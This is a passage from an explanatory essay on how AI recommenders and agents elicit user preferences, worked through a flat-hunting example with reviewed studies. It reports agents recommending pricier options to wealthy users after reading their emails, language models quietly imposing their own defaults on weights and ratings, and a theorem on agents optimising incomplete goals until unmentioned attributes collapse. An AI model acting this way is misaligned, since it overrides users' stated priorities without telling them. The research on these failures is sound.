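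GATE's only record of the user's preferences is the transcript. It has no explicit preference model, which caused two problems that a model of the user's weights could have reduced. The first was poor choice of questions. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, an open model, predictions were about as good, but Mixtral tended to fixate on the first interest a person mentioned. One participant who liked post-apocalyptic fiction got more than ten questions about it, then asked to talk about running. Mixtral then asked about articles on how running builds resilience in emergencies. By then, another question on the original subject would have had almost no value of information.

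The other problem was interpreting answers. When GPT-4o made predictions from the same transcripts, it did worse on email addresses because it took mistaken answers too literally. For example, one participant said an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, and GPT-4o wrongly predicted they would reject an ordinary address that had one. A response model with moderate steepness would have treated a surprising answer as a possible slip.

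### Letting a formula choose and a language model speak

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divide the work differently. Their system, OPEN, uses GPT-4 for language and a formula for the preferences:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might affect a person's choice of article, such as whether it is about science, and ranks them by likely importance.
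2. The system starts with a probability distribution over the weights on these features, with a wider spread for those that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers comparisons between two imaginary articles with two features each, and picks the one expected to reveal most about the weights.
4. GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question, with a sample headline for each side.
5. The person chooses, and the system updates the distribution using the logistic response model and Bayes' rule.

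In the test, people answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. About 40 people took part in each condition. OPEN's predictions improved more, and sooner, than those of a system that used GPT-4 alone to ask the questions and make the predictions.

Given the same questions and answers, the weighted formula predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript. This fits the flight experiments, in which several language models had more information about a user's priorities than their recommendations reflected. When the formula made the predictions, OPEN's comparisons also worked better than comparisons GPT-4 wrote. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than OPEN's comparisons. The formula couldn't use replies to open-ended questions, so the study can't show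 how the two would have worked together.

The language model was still necessary. Some participants saw the comparisons as raw lists of features, without the language model's help in interpreting them. Their answers led to significantly worse predictions, and one participant described being "thoroughly confused". Participants also ranked the ten features themselves, but these rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned.

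OPEN chooses questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the weights, not by their value of information. That is reasonable for news, where a better picture of someone's interests could improve thousands of later recommendations. For a single choice among three flats, it could lead to the question about gardens. *VISTA* (2026), which infers a person's values from a few survey answers, takes a middle course by favouring questions that should help predict the person's responses to a particular set of target questions over those that only reduce uncertainty about their values. A flat-hunting system could do something similar by asking only about attributes that differ between the available flats.

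The formula can be used to choose questions even without named weights. *BED-LLM* (2025) applies the same kind of calculation to written descriptions of a person's taste in films. In conversations with simulated users based on 200 such descriptions, it asked up to five questions and recommended ten films at each stage. The simulated users rated its films higher than those from a language model that chose questions without the calculation. The margin was smaller than in a guessing game where every question had a clear answer.

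### Beliefs about flats instead of priorities

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov et al., 2024) presents PEBOL, a system that keeps, for each item, a separate belief about how much the user would like it, rather than estimating weights. Each belief is a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. Both start at 1, which makes every degree of liking equally likely. The expected liking is α / (α + β).

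At each turn, the system picks an item that seems promising or uncertain, has a language model extract a short feature from its description, and asks whether the user wants that feature. A smaller language model then estimates, for every item, the probability that its description implies what the user said. The system adds this probability to the item's α and one minus the probability to its β. If the renter says yes to "somewhere quiet" and C's description implies quiet with probability 0.9, C's α becomes 1.9 and its β 1.1, so its expected liking rises from 0.5 to 0.63. A's description implies quiet with probability 0.4, so A's expected liking falls from 0.5 to 0.47.

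Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on 100 restaurants, 100 films and 100 recipes. For each experiment they simulated 100 users, each of whom liked one item and answered yes or no to ten questions. The score was 1 if the right item came first in the final list, a half if second, and so on down to a tenth for tenth place. Random lists would average about 0.03. The two comparison systems were language models that read all the descriptions and handled the whole conversation themselves.

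| Items | Best version of PEBOL | GPT-3.5 alone | Gemini Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Films | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Recipes | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

PEBOL used GPT-3.5 to write its questions, so GPT-3.5 alone is a fairer comparison than Gemini, and PEBOL's gain over it is large. Its advantage over Gemini is clear only for restaurants. Besides its statistics, PEBOL benefited from a simple list of features it had already asked about, whereas GPT-3.5 alone sometimes repeated a question word for word. Without that list, the score of one version of PEBOL on restaurants fell from 0.27 to 0.16, about the same as Gemini's.

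PEBOL's beliefs determine its ranking and are easy to read, but they don't represent the user's priorities. A renter could see that C has an expected liking of 0.63 but would have no weight on quiet to correct. PEBOL also counts every answer equally, so saying yes to a quiet flat and to a bicycle shed would give both the same importance, even if the renter would give up the shed for a few pounds a month. PEBOL therefore suits a search for items with the right features better than a choice that depends on trade-offs.

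### Training a model to ask

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a language model to ask better questions instead of calculating the best one during the conversation. They begin with a complete written profile of a film viewer and order its contents from general to specific, so that favourite genres come before favourite directors. A large model writes a question for each piece of information. The researchers then remove the pieces one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. This gives them many partial profiles, each matched with the question that would recover the piece just removed. They train a small model, Gemma 7B, to produce that question.

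They tested the result on simulated viewers, with up to ten questions each. The trained model's reconstructed profiles scored 0.68 on ROUGE and 0.49 on BLEU, which measure wording shared with the true profiles on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 0.40 and 0.28. As intended, the trained model began with broad subjects such as genre and period, then moved on to details such as special effects and humour.

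A model that matches the wording of a profile won't necessarily recommend good films. The trained model may partly have learned which headings these profiles usually contain, since the training and test profiles came from the same kind of source. The method also rewards filling every gap in the profile, even those that couldn't affect a recommendation. A model trained this way would eventually ask the renter about gardens, though later than about rent.

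The four designs differ in what remains after the questions end.

| Design | What it keeps | How it chooses the next question | Evidence | Explicit preference model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | The transcript | GPT-4 decides | 388 people, three tasks | No |
| OPEN | Weights on ten named features | Largest expected reduction in uncertainty | About 40 people per condition, one task | Yes, if users can also correct the weights |
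| PEBOL | A belief about each item | Promising or uncertain items | 100 simulated users per experiment | Partly, since it ranks items without recording priorities |
| Trained questioner | A written profile | Learned order, from general to specific | Simulated users, films only | No, since nothing uses the profile to rank options |

### Studies with people in 2026

OPEN's experiment, which used GPT-4 and news articles, remains the most direct comparison between an explicit model and a chatbot. More recent studies with people have mostly addressed other questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested editable profiles, which get more information from one question than a bare choice between two options does, but they didn't test a chatbot that kept only a transcript.

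In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, each clarifying question offered two options and gave a benefit and a drawback of each, so participants could see what they would give up. For the flats, the assistant might ask, "Would you rather have a quiet flat that costs £300 more a month, or a cheaper one with some traffic noise?" The assistant asked about two of the three decisions in each scenario and made the third at random. But it combined paragraphs the researchers had written in advance and didn't model the user's weights, so the experiment concerns only the effects of being asked.

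The best form of question may also change during a conversation. In a preliminary study, *When and How to Ask* (2026) showed people eight dialogues at different stages and let them choose the system's next reply. No single type of question suited every stage. Early on, people mostly preferred questions about attributes, such as "How much does noise bother you?", to questions about particular items. This early preference could conflict with the value of information, which is higher for "A or C?" from the start. But people who haven't yet looked closely at A and C may find the comparison hard to answer, which would make their answers less reliable and lower the question's value.

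### When to stop asking

Chajewska and colleagues stop asking questions when the expected loss falls below a chosen threshold. The expected loss is how much worse, on average, they expect the current recommendation to be than the best option for that person. They tested this rule on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women, using four fifths of the records to estimate the starting distribution and the rest to stand in for new patients.

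| Threshold | Average number of questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3 to 3.9 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9 to 9.0 | 0.001 to 0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover women of different ages, and the losses are on a scale from 0 to 1. These are very few questions for a decision with 108 possible outcomes. The system tended to overestimate the remaining loss, so it rarely stopped too soon. But with the looser threshold, at least one woman got a recommendation much worse than her best option, which a low average can hide. The answers came from recorded utilities and were perfectly consistent, so real patients would probably have needed more questions.

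For the renter, the expected loss from recommending A at the start is 0.0405. If the threshold is 0.03, the system asks "A or C?" If the renter says "A", the expected loss falls to 0.013 and the system stops. If the renter says "C", the expected loss from the new recommendation is 0.053, higher than before the question, because the answer contradicted the system's earlier estimate. A surprising answer like this is a good reason to continue, because another comparison that separated the two kinds of renter equally well would now reduce the expected loss by about 0.026 on average, nearly twice as much as the first. After the answer "A", another such comparison would not reduce it at all on its own.

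A threshold on the loss ignores whether more questions would help. If a renter answers almost at random, the expected loss may never fall far enough, and the system would keep asking. Boutilier's rule avoids this by comparing the value of each question with its cost. His experiments used costs from 0.01 to 0.08. At 0.01, a system should ask the renter "A or C?", while at 0.02, a system that looks one question ahead should recommend A. Choosing the cost is difficult because it requires judging how much a person's time and patience are worth compared with a better flat.

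*VISTA* stops asking questions when the best remaining one is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the best first question would have revealed. This adapts the number of questions to each person without having to assign a value to their effort. It can still stop too late, because a question can reveal enough to meet this threshold without affecting the decision.

Without a rule of this kind, a language model stops asking questions at its own discretion. *Beyond expert users* gives an example of GPT-5.2 ending a conversation too early. In another example, GPT-5.2 found the right item after 20 questions over ten turns, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked eight questions over four turns and failed. A user may accept 20 questions when choosing a flat but not when choosing a film, and a model that estimates neither the expected loss nor the effort of answering more questions has no clear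 basis for distinguishing the two cases.

The number of questions is also a poor measure of the burden on the user. In the GATE experiments, people generally found answering questions for five minutes no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and yes-or-no questions and examples were among the easiest. OPEN's participants reported similar effort for its comparisons and GPT-4's open-ended questions. Chajewska and colleagues suggest counting harder questions as more burdensome, and a second question in a row about the same outcome as less burdensome, since the person already has that outcome in mind. A flat-hunting system could therefore ask two questions about noise together instead of returning to the subject later.

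## How an explicit model can still misstate the user's priorities

A system with an explicit preference model can still recommend the wrong flat after the renter has answered every question and checked the weights. The answers may depend on how the system asked the questions, or the list of attributes may leave out something that matters to the renter. The language model may also have filled in part of the preference model without asking, or inferred priorities from facts about the renter's life. These errors are easier to find in a short list of weights than in a chat transcript, but because the weights are numbers, the renter may mistake a guess for a measurement.

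### Preferences that form during the questions

Swing weights and value-of-information calculations assume that a renter already has priorities, which good questions can uncover. From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues argued that people often have no settled priorities until someone asks, and then construct them from whatever the question brings to mind. Their best-known evidence came from pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the first gamble but put a higher price on the second. If each gamble had a fixed value for them, they would have put the higher price on the one they chose. Slovic argued that naming a price draws people's attention to sums of money, so the size of the prize influences them more than it does when they choose.

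Slovic and his colleagues also found that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they adjust one option until it seems as good as another. A renter who cares most about quiet might therefore pick C over A, but name a fairly small sum when asked how much extra rent C's quiet is worth. A system that inferred the renter's priorities from the choice would give quiet a larger weight than one that inferred them from the sum, and it isn't obvious which would be right.

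In an experiment published in 2003, Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray tested whether a shopping agent's questions have this kind of effect. People shopped for a backpacking tent in an online store, as the two describe in a chapter of *Online Consumer Psychology* (2005), edited by Haugtvedt, Machleit and Yalch. The agent asked one group how much they cared about weight and warranty, and the other how much they cared about durability and the fabric of the outer sheet. It then ranked the tents using only each shopper's two answers, although shoppers could look at every tent in the store.

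Most shoppers chose a tent that was better on the attributes the agent had asked about. The effect was strongest when shoppers had to choose between a lighter tent and a more durable one. It disappeared in a version of the store where lighter tents were also more durable.

The ranking could explain part of this, since tents that did well on the chosen attributes came first in the list. Häubl and Murray then had the same people choose between pairs of tents without the agent. Shoppers whose preferences the agent had affected still showed a 48% greater preference for the attributes it had asked about than for the others. The order of the original list can't account for this later preference, though the shoppers may have been justifying their first choice to themselves.

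Murray and Häubl consider three explanations. The questions may have brought some attributes to mind, the sorted list may have made those attributes easier to compare, or shoppers may have assumed that an agent would only ask about things that matter. They prefer the third explanation because they think the other two would also have affected choices in the store without trade-offs. This is weak evidence, since a shopper in that store would have chosen much the same tent whichever attribute they favoured.

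When the store said that the attributes it asked about were important to other buyers, shoppers searched for an average of 63 seconds and looked at 7.8 tents. When it said that other buyers thought the attributes unimportant, shoppers searched for 84 seconds and looked at 9.6. A reassuring reason for a question may therefore make people check the results less.

In the example of the flats, this is a reason not to ask only the question with the highest value of information. Asking "A or C?" makes the renter think about rent and quiet, so the commute might matter less to them than it would have after a different question. The system would record this as a preference the renter already had, even though its question helped produce it.

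A chatbot without a preference model influences people too. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a personal focus. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions to support a person's reasoning about a dilemma without recommending anything. Every conversation began with the same message, so that participants couldn't reveal which way they were leaning and have the model agree. A control group read a fixed AI-written text on the same screen but couldn't reply. If even a neutral "thinking partner" can shift priorities, removing the preference model's weights will remove the record of what the system concluded without removing the influence.

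Forming a preference during a conversation isn't necessarily a fault. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to reflect on trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift want to combine the evidence that people construct their preferences with the older view that people have stable utilities. How much people already know about their preferences, and how much they discover, may also vary from one purchase to another. *Do I Really Want to Buy This?* (Klein, Walsh and Zhang, 2025) uses click records from a large Central Asian shopping site to study how much people learn about their own preferences while searching for a smartphone.

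If the renter had no prior view of how much quiet mattered, there is no true weight to compare with the model's. A more useful test is whether the renter gives similar answers to differently worded questions and still agrees with the weights a few days later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should also measure how their systems change people's preferences over time and decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. A modest version for a flat search would be to ask about every attribute on which the flats differ before asking the renter to compare any two.

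### An attribute nobody mentioned

Suppose a new flat, F, rates 0.95 for low rent, 0.95 for a short commute and 0.97 for quiet, so it beats A, B and C on everything in the model. With the quiet-loving renter's weights, it scores 0.96, far ahead of C's 0.655. But the renter has a dog, and the model doesn't include the fact that F doesn't allow dogs.

The methods for checking weights can't find this error because F comes first under every possible set of weights. Varying the weights doesn't change the recommendation, and every question about them has a value of zero, so the system would make a wrong recommendation with complete certainty.

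Adding the dog to the model may not be enough. Suppose "dogs allowed" becomes a fourth attribute, rated 0 for F and 1 for the other flats, while the original three keep their relative weights. If the new attribute has a weight of 0.1, F still ranks above C, with a score of 0.864 against 0.69. C overtakes F only when the attribute gets more than about 23% of the total weight. A renter who would never give up the dog needs a hard constraint that excludes flats where dogs aren't allowed.

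Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about incomplete utility functions. A person cares about L attributes of the world but gives an agent a utility function that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and so does the agent's incomplete version with every attribute it mentions.
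- Resources are limited, so the agent can't keep raising everything at once.
- The agent goes on changing the world until its own utility function is as high as it can get.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm.

Under these conditions, the person eventually ends up worse off than at the start, and the loss has no limit if the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the agent's utility function leaves out and however the agent optimises. As long as an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the agent can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the function includes. If the process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum.

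Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four levels, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The system's utility function includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no level can go below zero.

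| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | What the system measures | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout. True utility also rises at first, because revenue and engagement were low, so anyone who judged the system by its early results would have approved of it. True utility then falls below its starting level.

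The theorem doesn't apply directly to a flat search, because a recommender picks from a list and can't make a flat worse to lower its rent. The renter can lose at most the difference between the best and worst flats on the list. But the market can produce a similar pattern. A flat that is cheap, central and quiet probably has some drawback, or someone would have taken it already. The longer the list and the harder a system searches it for the best score on those three attributes, the more likely it is to find flats like F, whose drawbacks are in attributes the score leaves out.

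Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In one, the agent leaves every unmentioned attribute as it is, so any gain in its own utility function is a real gain for the person. A flat-hunting system could similarly warn the renter whenever a flat differs from their current home in a way they haven't discussed. If the current home allows dogs, the system would warn them about the ban in F's listing. But homes differ in too many ways for the system or the listing to cover them all.

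In the other remedy, the person sees the result at regular intervals and can change the utility function or switch the agent off. This guarantees little by itself. In the worst case, the agent does great damage to an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before the person can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The person does become better off if the agent never wastes resources and doesn't move too far between checks, and if the person always tells it to work on the attributes that currently matter most to them per unit of resource. In theory, combining both remedies can lead to the best possible outcome if the person always knows which attributes currently matter most and least.

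A recommendation is a natural place for such a check, because the renter can reject F before a lease is signed. If the agent had authority to sign the lease, the renter would lose that chance.

Some reasons for choosing a flat may not fit a list of attributes. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020), in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, asked 23 people to pick their favourites from 12 articles and 12 images and explain why. Features of the item came up in 57% of the explanations, people's own activities and interests in 83%, and feelings, associations or curiosity in 54% (77% for images). Choosing a picture matters less than choosing a home, and all the participants worked for a large software company. Still, a renter who looks round a flat and can picture living there has a reason to choose it that the weights on rent, commute and quiet don't include.

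### How the language model's defaults return

A language model's default preferences can still affect an explicit model meant to replace them with the renter's priorities. The language model often helps build the explicit model, and its defaults can influence which attributes it picks, how it turns the renter's words into weights or how it rates the flats.

An explicit model can misstate the user's priorities by omitting an attribute. If the language model lists rent and commute but leaves out quiet, B beats C on both remaining attributes, so the renter who values quiet can't get C by adjusting the weights. With their weights on rent and commute rescaled to 0.4 and 0.6, B scores 0.70, A 0.54 and C 0.36.

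The model can also favour a flat by dividing one concern into several attributes. Suppose it lists rent, deposit and bills separately, and each flat's three ratings are identical. A and B tied when rent was the only cost attribute, but with equal weights on the resulting five attributes, A scores 0.70, B 0.50 and C 0.45. The longer list makes money count three times as much as quiet, although nobody chose that weighting.

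A developer's instructions can also limit the attributes. When Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model propose reasons for a choice, they tell it to give short, general tastes, such as a liking for irreverent humour, and to exclude judgments of quality, such as one film having better acting. This suits their purpose because a taste carries over to other films. But someone who chooses films mainly for the acting may find that none of the proposed reasons fits, and editing their profile helps only if they notice that acting is missing.

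Even when a preference model includes the right attributes, describing priorities in words leaves room for the AI's defaults. Suppose the renter says, "Quiet matters most, but I'm on a budget." Both of the following readings put quiet first and rent second.

| Reading | Rent | Commute | Quiet | Score of A | Score of C | Best flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget as a mild concern | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.580 | 0.645 | C |
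| Budget as a serious limit | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.642 | 0.606 | A |

The sentence doesn't specify which is correct, so the choice between A and C depends on the language model's assumptions about what people on a budget want. The shopping agents in Allouah and colleagues' experiments also had to interpret a prompt that described the user as price sensitive, and they interpreted it differently. The renter can avoid relying on the model's assumptions by giving the swing weights directly, though that takes more effort than writing a sentence.

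Ratings of the flats can also introduce bias, because many of them require judgment. A listing gives the rent as a number but might describe the street as "lively", which the language model has to turn into a rating for quiet. If it rates A at 0.8 for quiet instead of 0.5, A scores 0.67 with the quiet-loving renter's weights and beats C. A model biased towards cheap flats might give A the higher rating while leaving the weights as the renter set them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which tests AI agents on consumer choices, warns that such agents may inherit and amplify human biases. A label, a flattering description or a place at the top of the list could each affect a rating before the formula uses it.

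Even a plain number such as the rent needs a scale. In the original model, £1,500 a month rates 0 and £1,000 rates 1. If the language model sets the bottom of the scale at £2,000, perhaps because other flats in its data cost that much, the ratings for rent become 0.95 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.65 for C. A renter with weights of 0.5 on rent, 0.3 on the commute and 0.2 on quiet should take A, but the new scale puts B ahead, with a total of 0.70 to A's 0.665. This happens because the renter meant half the total weight to cover a £500 difference in rent, and the system has spread it over £1,000.

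The explicit model does leave something to inspect at each of these steps. The renter can read the list of attributes, the weights, the ratings and the scales, and correct any of them. A language model that just answers "take A" may also have ignored quiet, misjudged the budget or misread the listing, but nobody could tell which. Developers can also give the language model less to do by letting renters set the weights, taking journey times from maps, and replacing the word "lively" with a noise measurement. Listing the attributes is the hardest step to take away from the language model, since people often use one because nobody has a complete list.

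### Personal data and priorities

Letting an assistant learn what the renter wants from their email and files, instead of asking them, is risky. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, a study by Priyanshu and colleagues, agents recommended more expensive options to wealthier users.

The 32 invented users, all called Alex, covered every combination of five characteristics with two levels each: finances (wealthy or financially troubled), employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agents acted as personal purchasing assistants for flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance in Colorado and doctoral programmes in computer science. Users asked for something suitable, the cheapest option, the best quality or something within a fixed limit. Nobody told the agents to consider wealth. The paper's introduction describes them as prompted to act in the user's best interest, while its discussion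 of limitations calls the prompt neutral.

The researchers varied what the agents could read across 14 conditions. An agent had either no personal information, the full profile in its prompt, a tool for looking up the profile (sometimes with one characteristic blocked), or an inbox of ten emails, some or all of which it could open. The subject lines were the same for rich and poor users, but the contents differed. For example, an email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 in one inbox and wages of $31,400 in another.

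Each agent recommended five options. The table shows how many more dollars per flight these options cost on average for the 16 wealthy users than for the 16 poor ones, across all four kinds of request.

| What the agent could read | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject lines only | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Any two emails | 68 | 149 | 248 | 175 |
| All ten emails | 23 | 41 | 59 | 91 |
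| Whole profile | 107 | 92 | 198 | 177 |
| Profile without finances | −11 | −1 | 4 | 17 |
| Profile without employment | 117 | 123 | 224 | 197 |

Blocking the financial entry almost removed the gap, which is good evidence that wealth caused it. Blocking employment left the gap in place or widened it, as with health insurance, where GPT-5.5's gap rose from $122 to $171 a month. Reading more didn't always make the gap larger. When limited to two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial ones in 97% of trials, and Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the rest of the inbox diluted their effect when the model could read everything.

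The agents steered wealthy users towards expensive options more than they helped poor users save. Compared with agents that had no personal information, they recommended flights costing $85 more to wealthy users and $51 less to poor users. They recommended insurance costing $172 more to wealthy users and $14 less to poor users, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

A model can have the data without using it this way. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, yet its gap for flights was only $13. That is encouraging, though the study doesn't explain the difference. The study was limited to single-request conversations with invented users who were either clearly rich or clearly poor. Real inboxes would give weaker and more mixed signals of wealth. The researchers also left out some results because models had made up options.

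Suppose the renter with weights of 0.5 on rent, 0.3 on the commute and 0.2 on quiet has a large salary but is saving to start a business. An agent that reads the renter's payslip might swap the weights on rent and quiet. It would then recommend C instead of A, although C costs £300 more a month and scores 0.18 lower by the renter's own priorities. The payslip correctly shows that the renter can afford C, but it doesn't show how much the renter wants to save.

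Such data may still predict priorities correctly on average, so income could reasonably affect a first guess, which the renter's answers then replace. Personal data also have a proper use elsewhere in the model. Calculating the commute requires a work address, a payslip can show whether a landlord would accept the renter, and a vet's bill would have revealed the dog.

An explicit model can separate these uses by labelling each entry as something the renter said or something the system inferred, and by asking before an inference changes a weight. Asking "I've assumed rent matters less because of your salary. Is that right?" would be enough to let the renter with the business plan correct the assumption. Priyanshu and colleagues didn't test such labels or questions. In their tests, a numerical price limit worked well for most of the capable models, but an agent given weights instead of a limit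 could respect them and still let the salary affect how it rates the flats.

### Corrections and checks

Showing the weights is the simplest correction, but people may not be able to judge them. Schnabel and colleagues note that attribute weights can be difficult for people who don't know the subject, so designers mostly use them in systems for experts. Few renters can say whether 0.5 is too high a weight for quiet, so a system should also show the implied price, such as £560 a month for C's extra quiet over A. Displayed weights may also influence the user. If people construct their priorities while answering, a renter who sees 0.5 on quiet may come to agree with it.

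Criticising a suggestion is easier than thinking of every requirement in advance, because the renter reacts to a real flat. Someone who sees F's listing will say "I have a dog". But they have to notice the problem, and a ban on pets may appear only in the lease. Criticism can also be ambiguous. If the quiet-loving renter rejects C as too expensive, they may mean that they can't pay more than £1,300, which removes C and leaves B as the best flat. Or they may mean that rent deserves more weight, and moving 0.15 from quiet to rent makes A the best. The system should ask which they meant before it changes anything.

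The system can also ask directly what is missing. "No" is an easy answer to "Anything else?", especially for someone who thinks they have been thorough, as many people in the GATE experiment did until they saw the test cases. A better question would be, "If a flat were cheaper, quieter and closer to work than all of these, what could still make you turn it down?" This question describes F before the system has found it. Renters still can't mention problems they have never encountered, and each further question reduces the benefit of having an assistant. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* argues that someone who had to specify every detail might as well do the task themselves.

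Other checks don't depend on the renter's self-knowledge. A developer can change one thing at a time and see whether the recommendation responds as it should. Starting from the weights that favour A, the developer might run the following tests.

| Change | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the weights on rent and quiet | A gives way to C | The displayed weights don't determine the recommendation |
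| List the flats in a different order | A stays | Position affects the ratings or the choice |
| Change the renter's salary, with every flat still affordable | A stays | Personal data affect the weights or ratings |
| Add a ban on dogs to A, for a renter with a dog | Another flat replaces A | The model doesn't take account of the dog |

The order test is necessary because the order of the options can affect a language model even when it is told to ignore that order. The test should cover the whole process, including the ratings. A weighted sum gives the same result in any order, so testing the formula alone would miss a model that rates a flat higher when it is listed first. Language models also vary between runs, so the developer should repeat each test before treating one changed answer as a fault.

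A recommendation shouldn't change every time the user's priorities do, either. If the quiet-loving renter moves 0.1 of the weight from quiet to rent, C is still the best flat, so the system shouldn't switch to A. The developer therefore has to calculate the right answer before running each test, which an explicit model makes possible. With a chatbot that has no explicit model, the developer can only check that large changes in what the renter says have a sensible effect.

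Renters can run a rough version themselves by pasting the list in reverse order, or by saying that a different attribute matters most. They have a reason to distrust the answer if it changes when the list is reversed, or if it stays the same when the priority changes, unless the chosen flat is best on everything. F would pass both tests and the salary test. It fails only the dog test, which a developer wouldn't run without first considering that dogs might matter.
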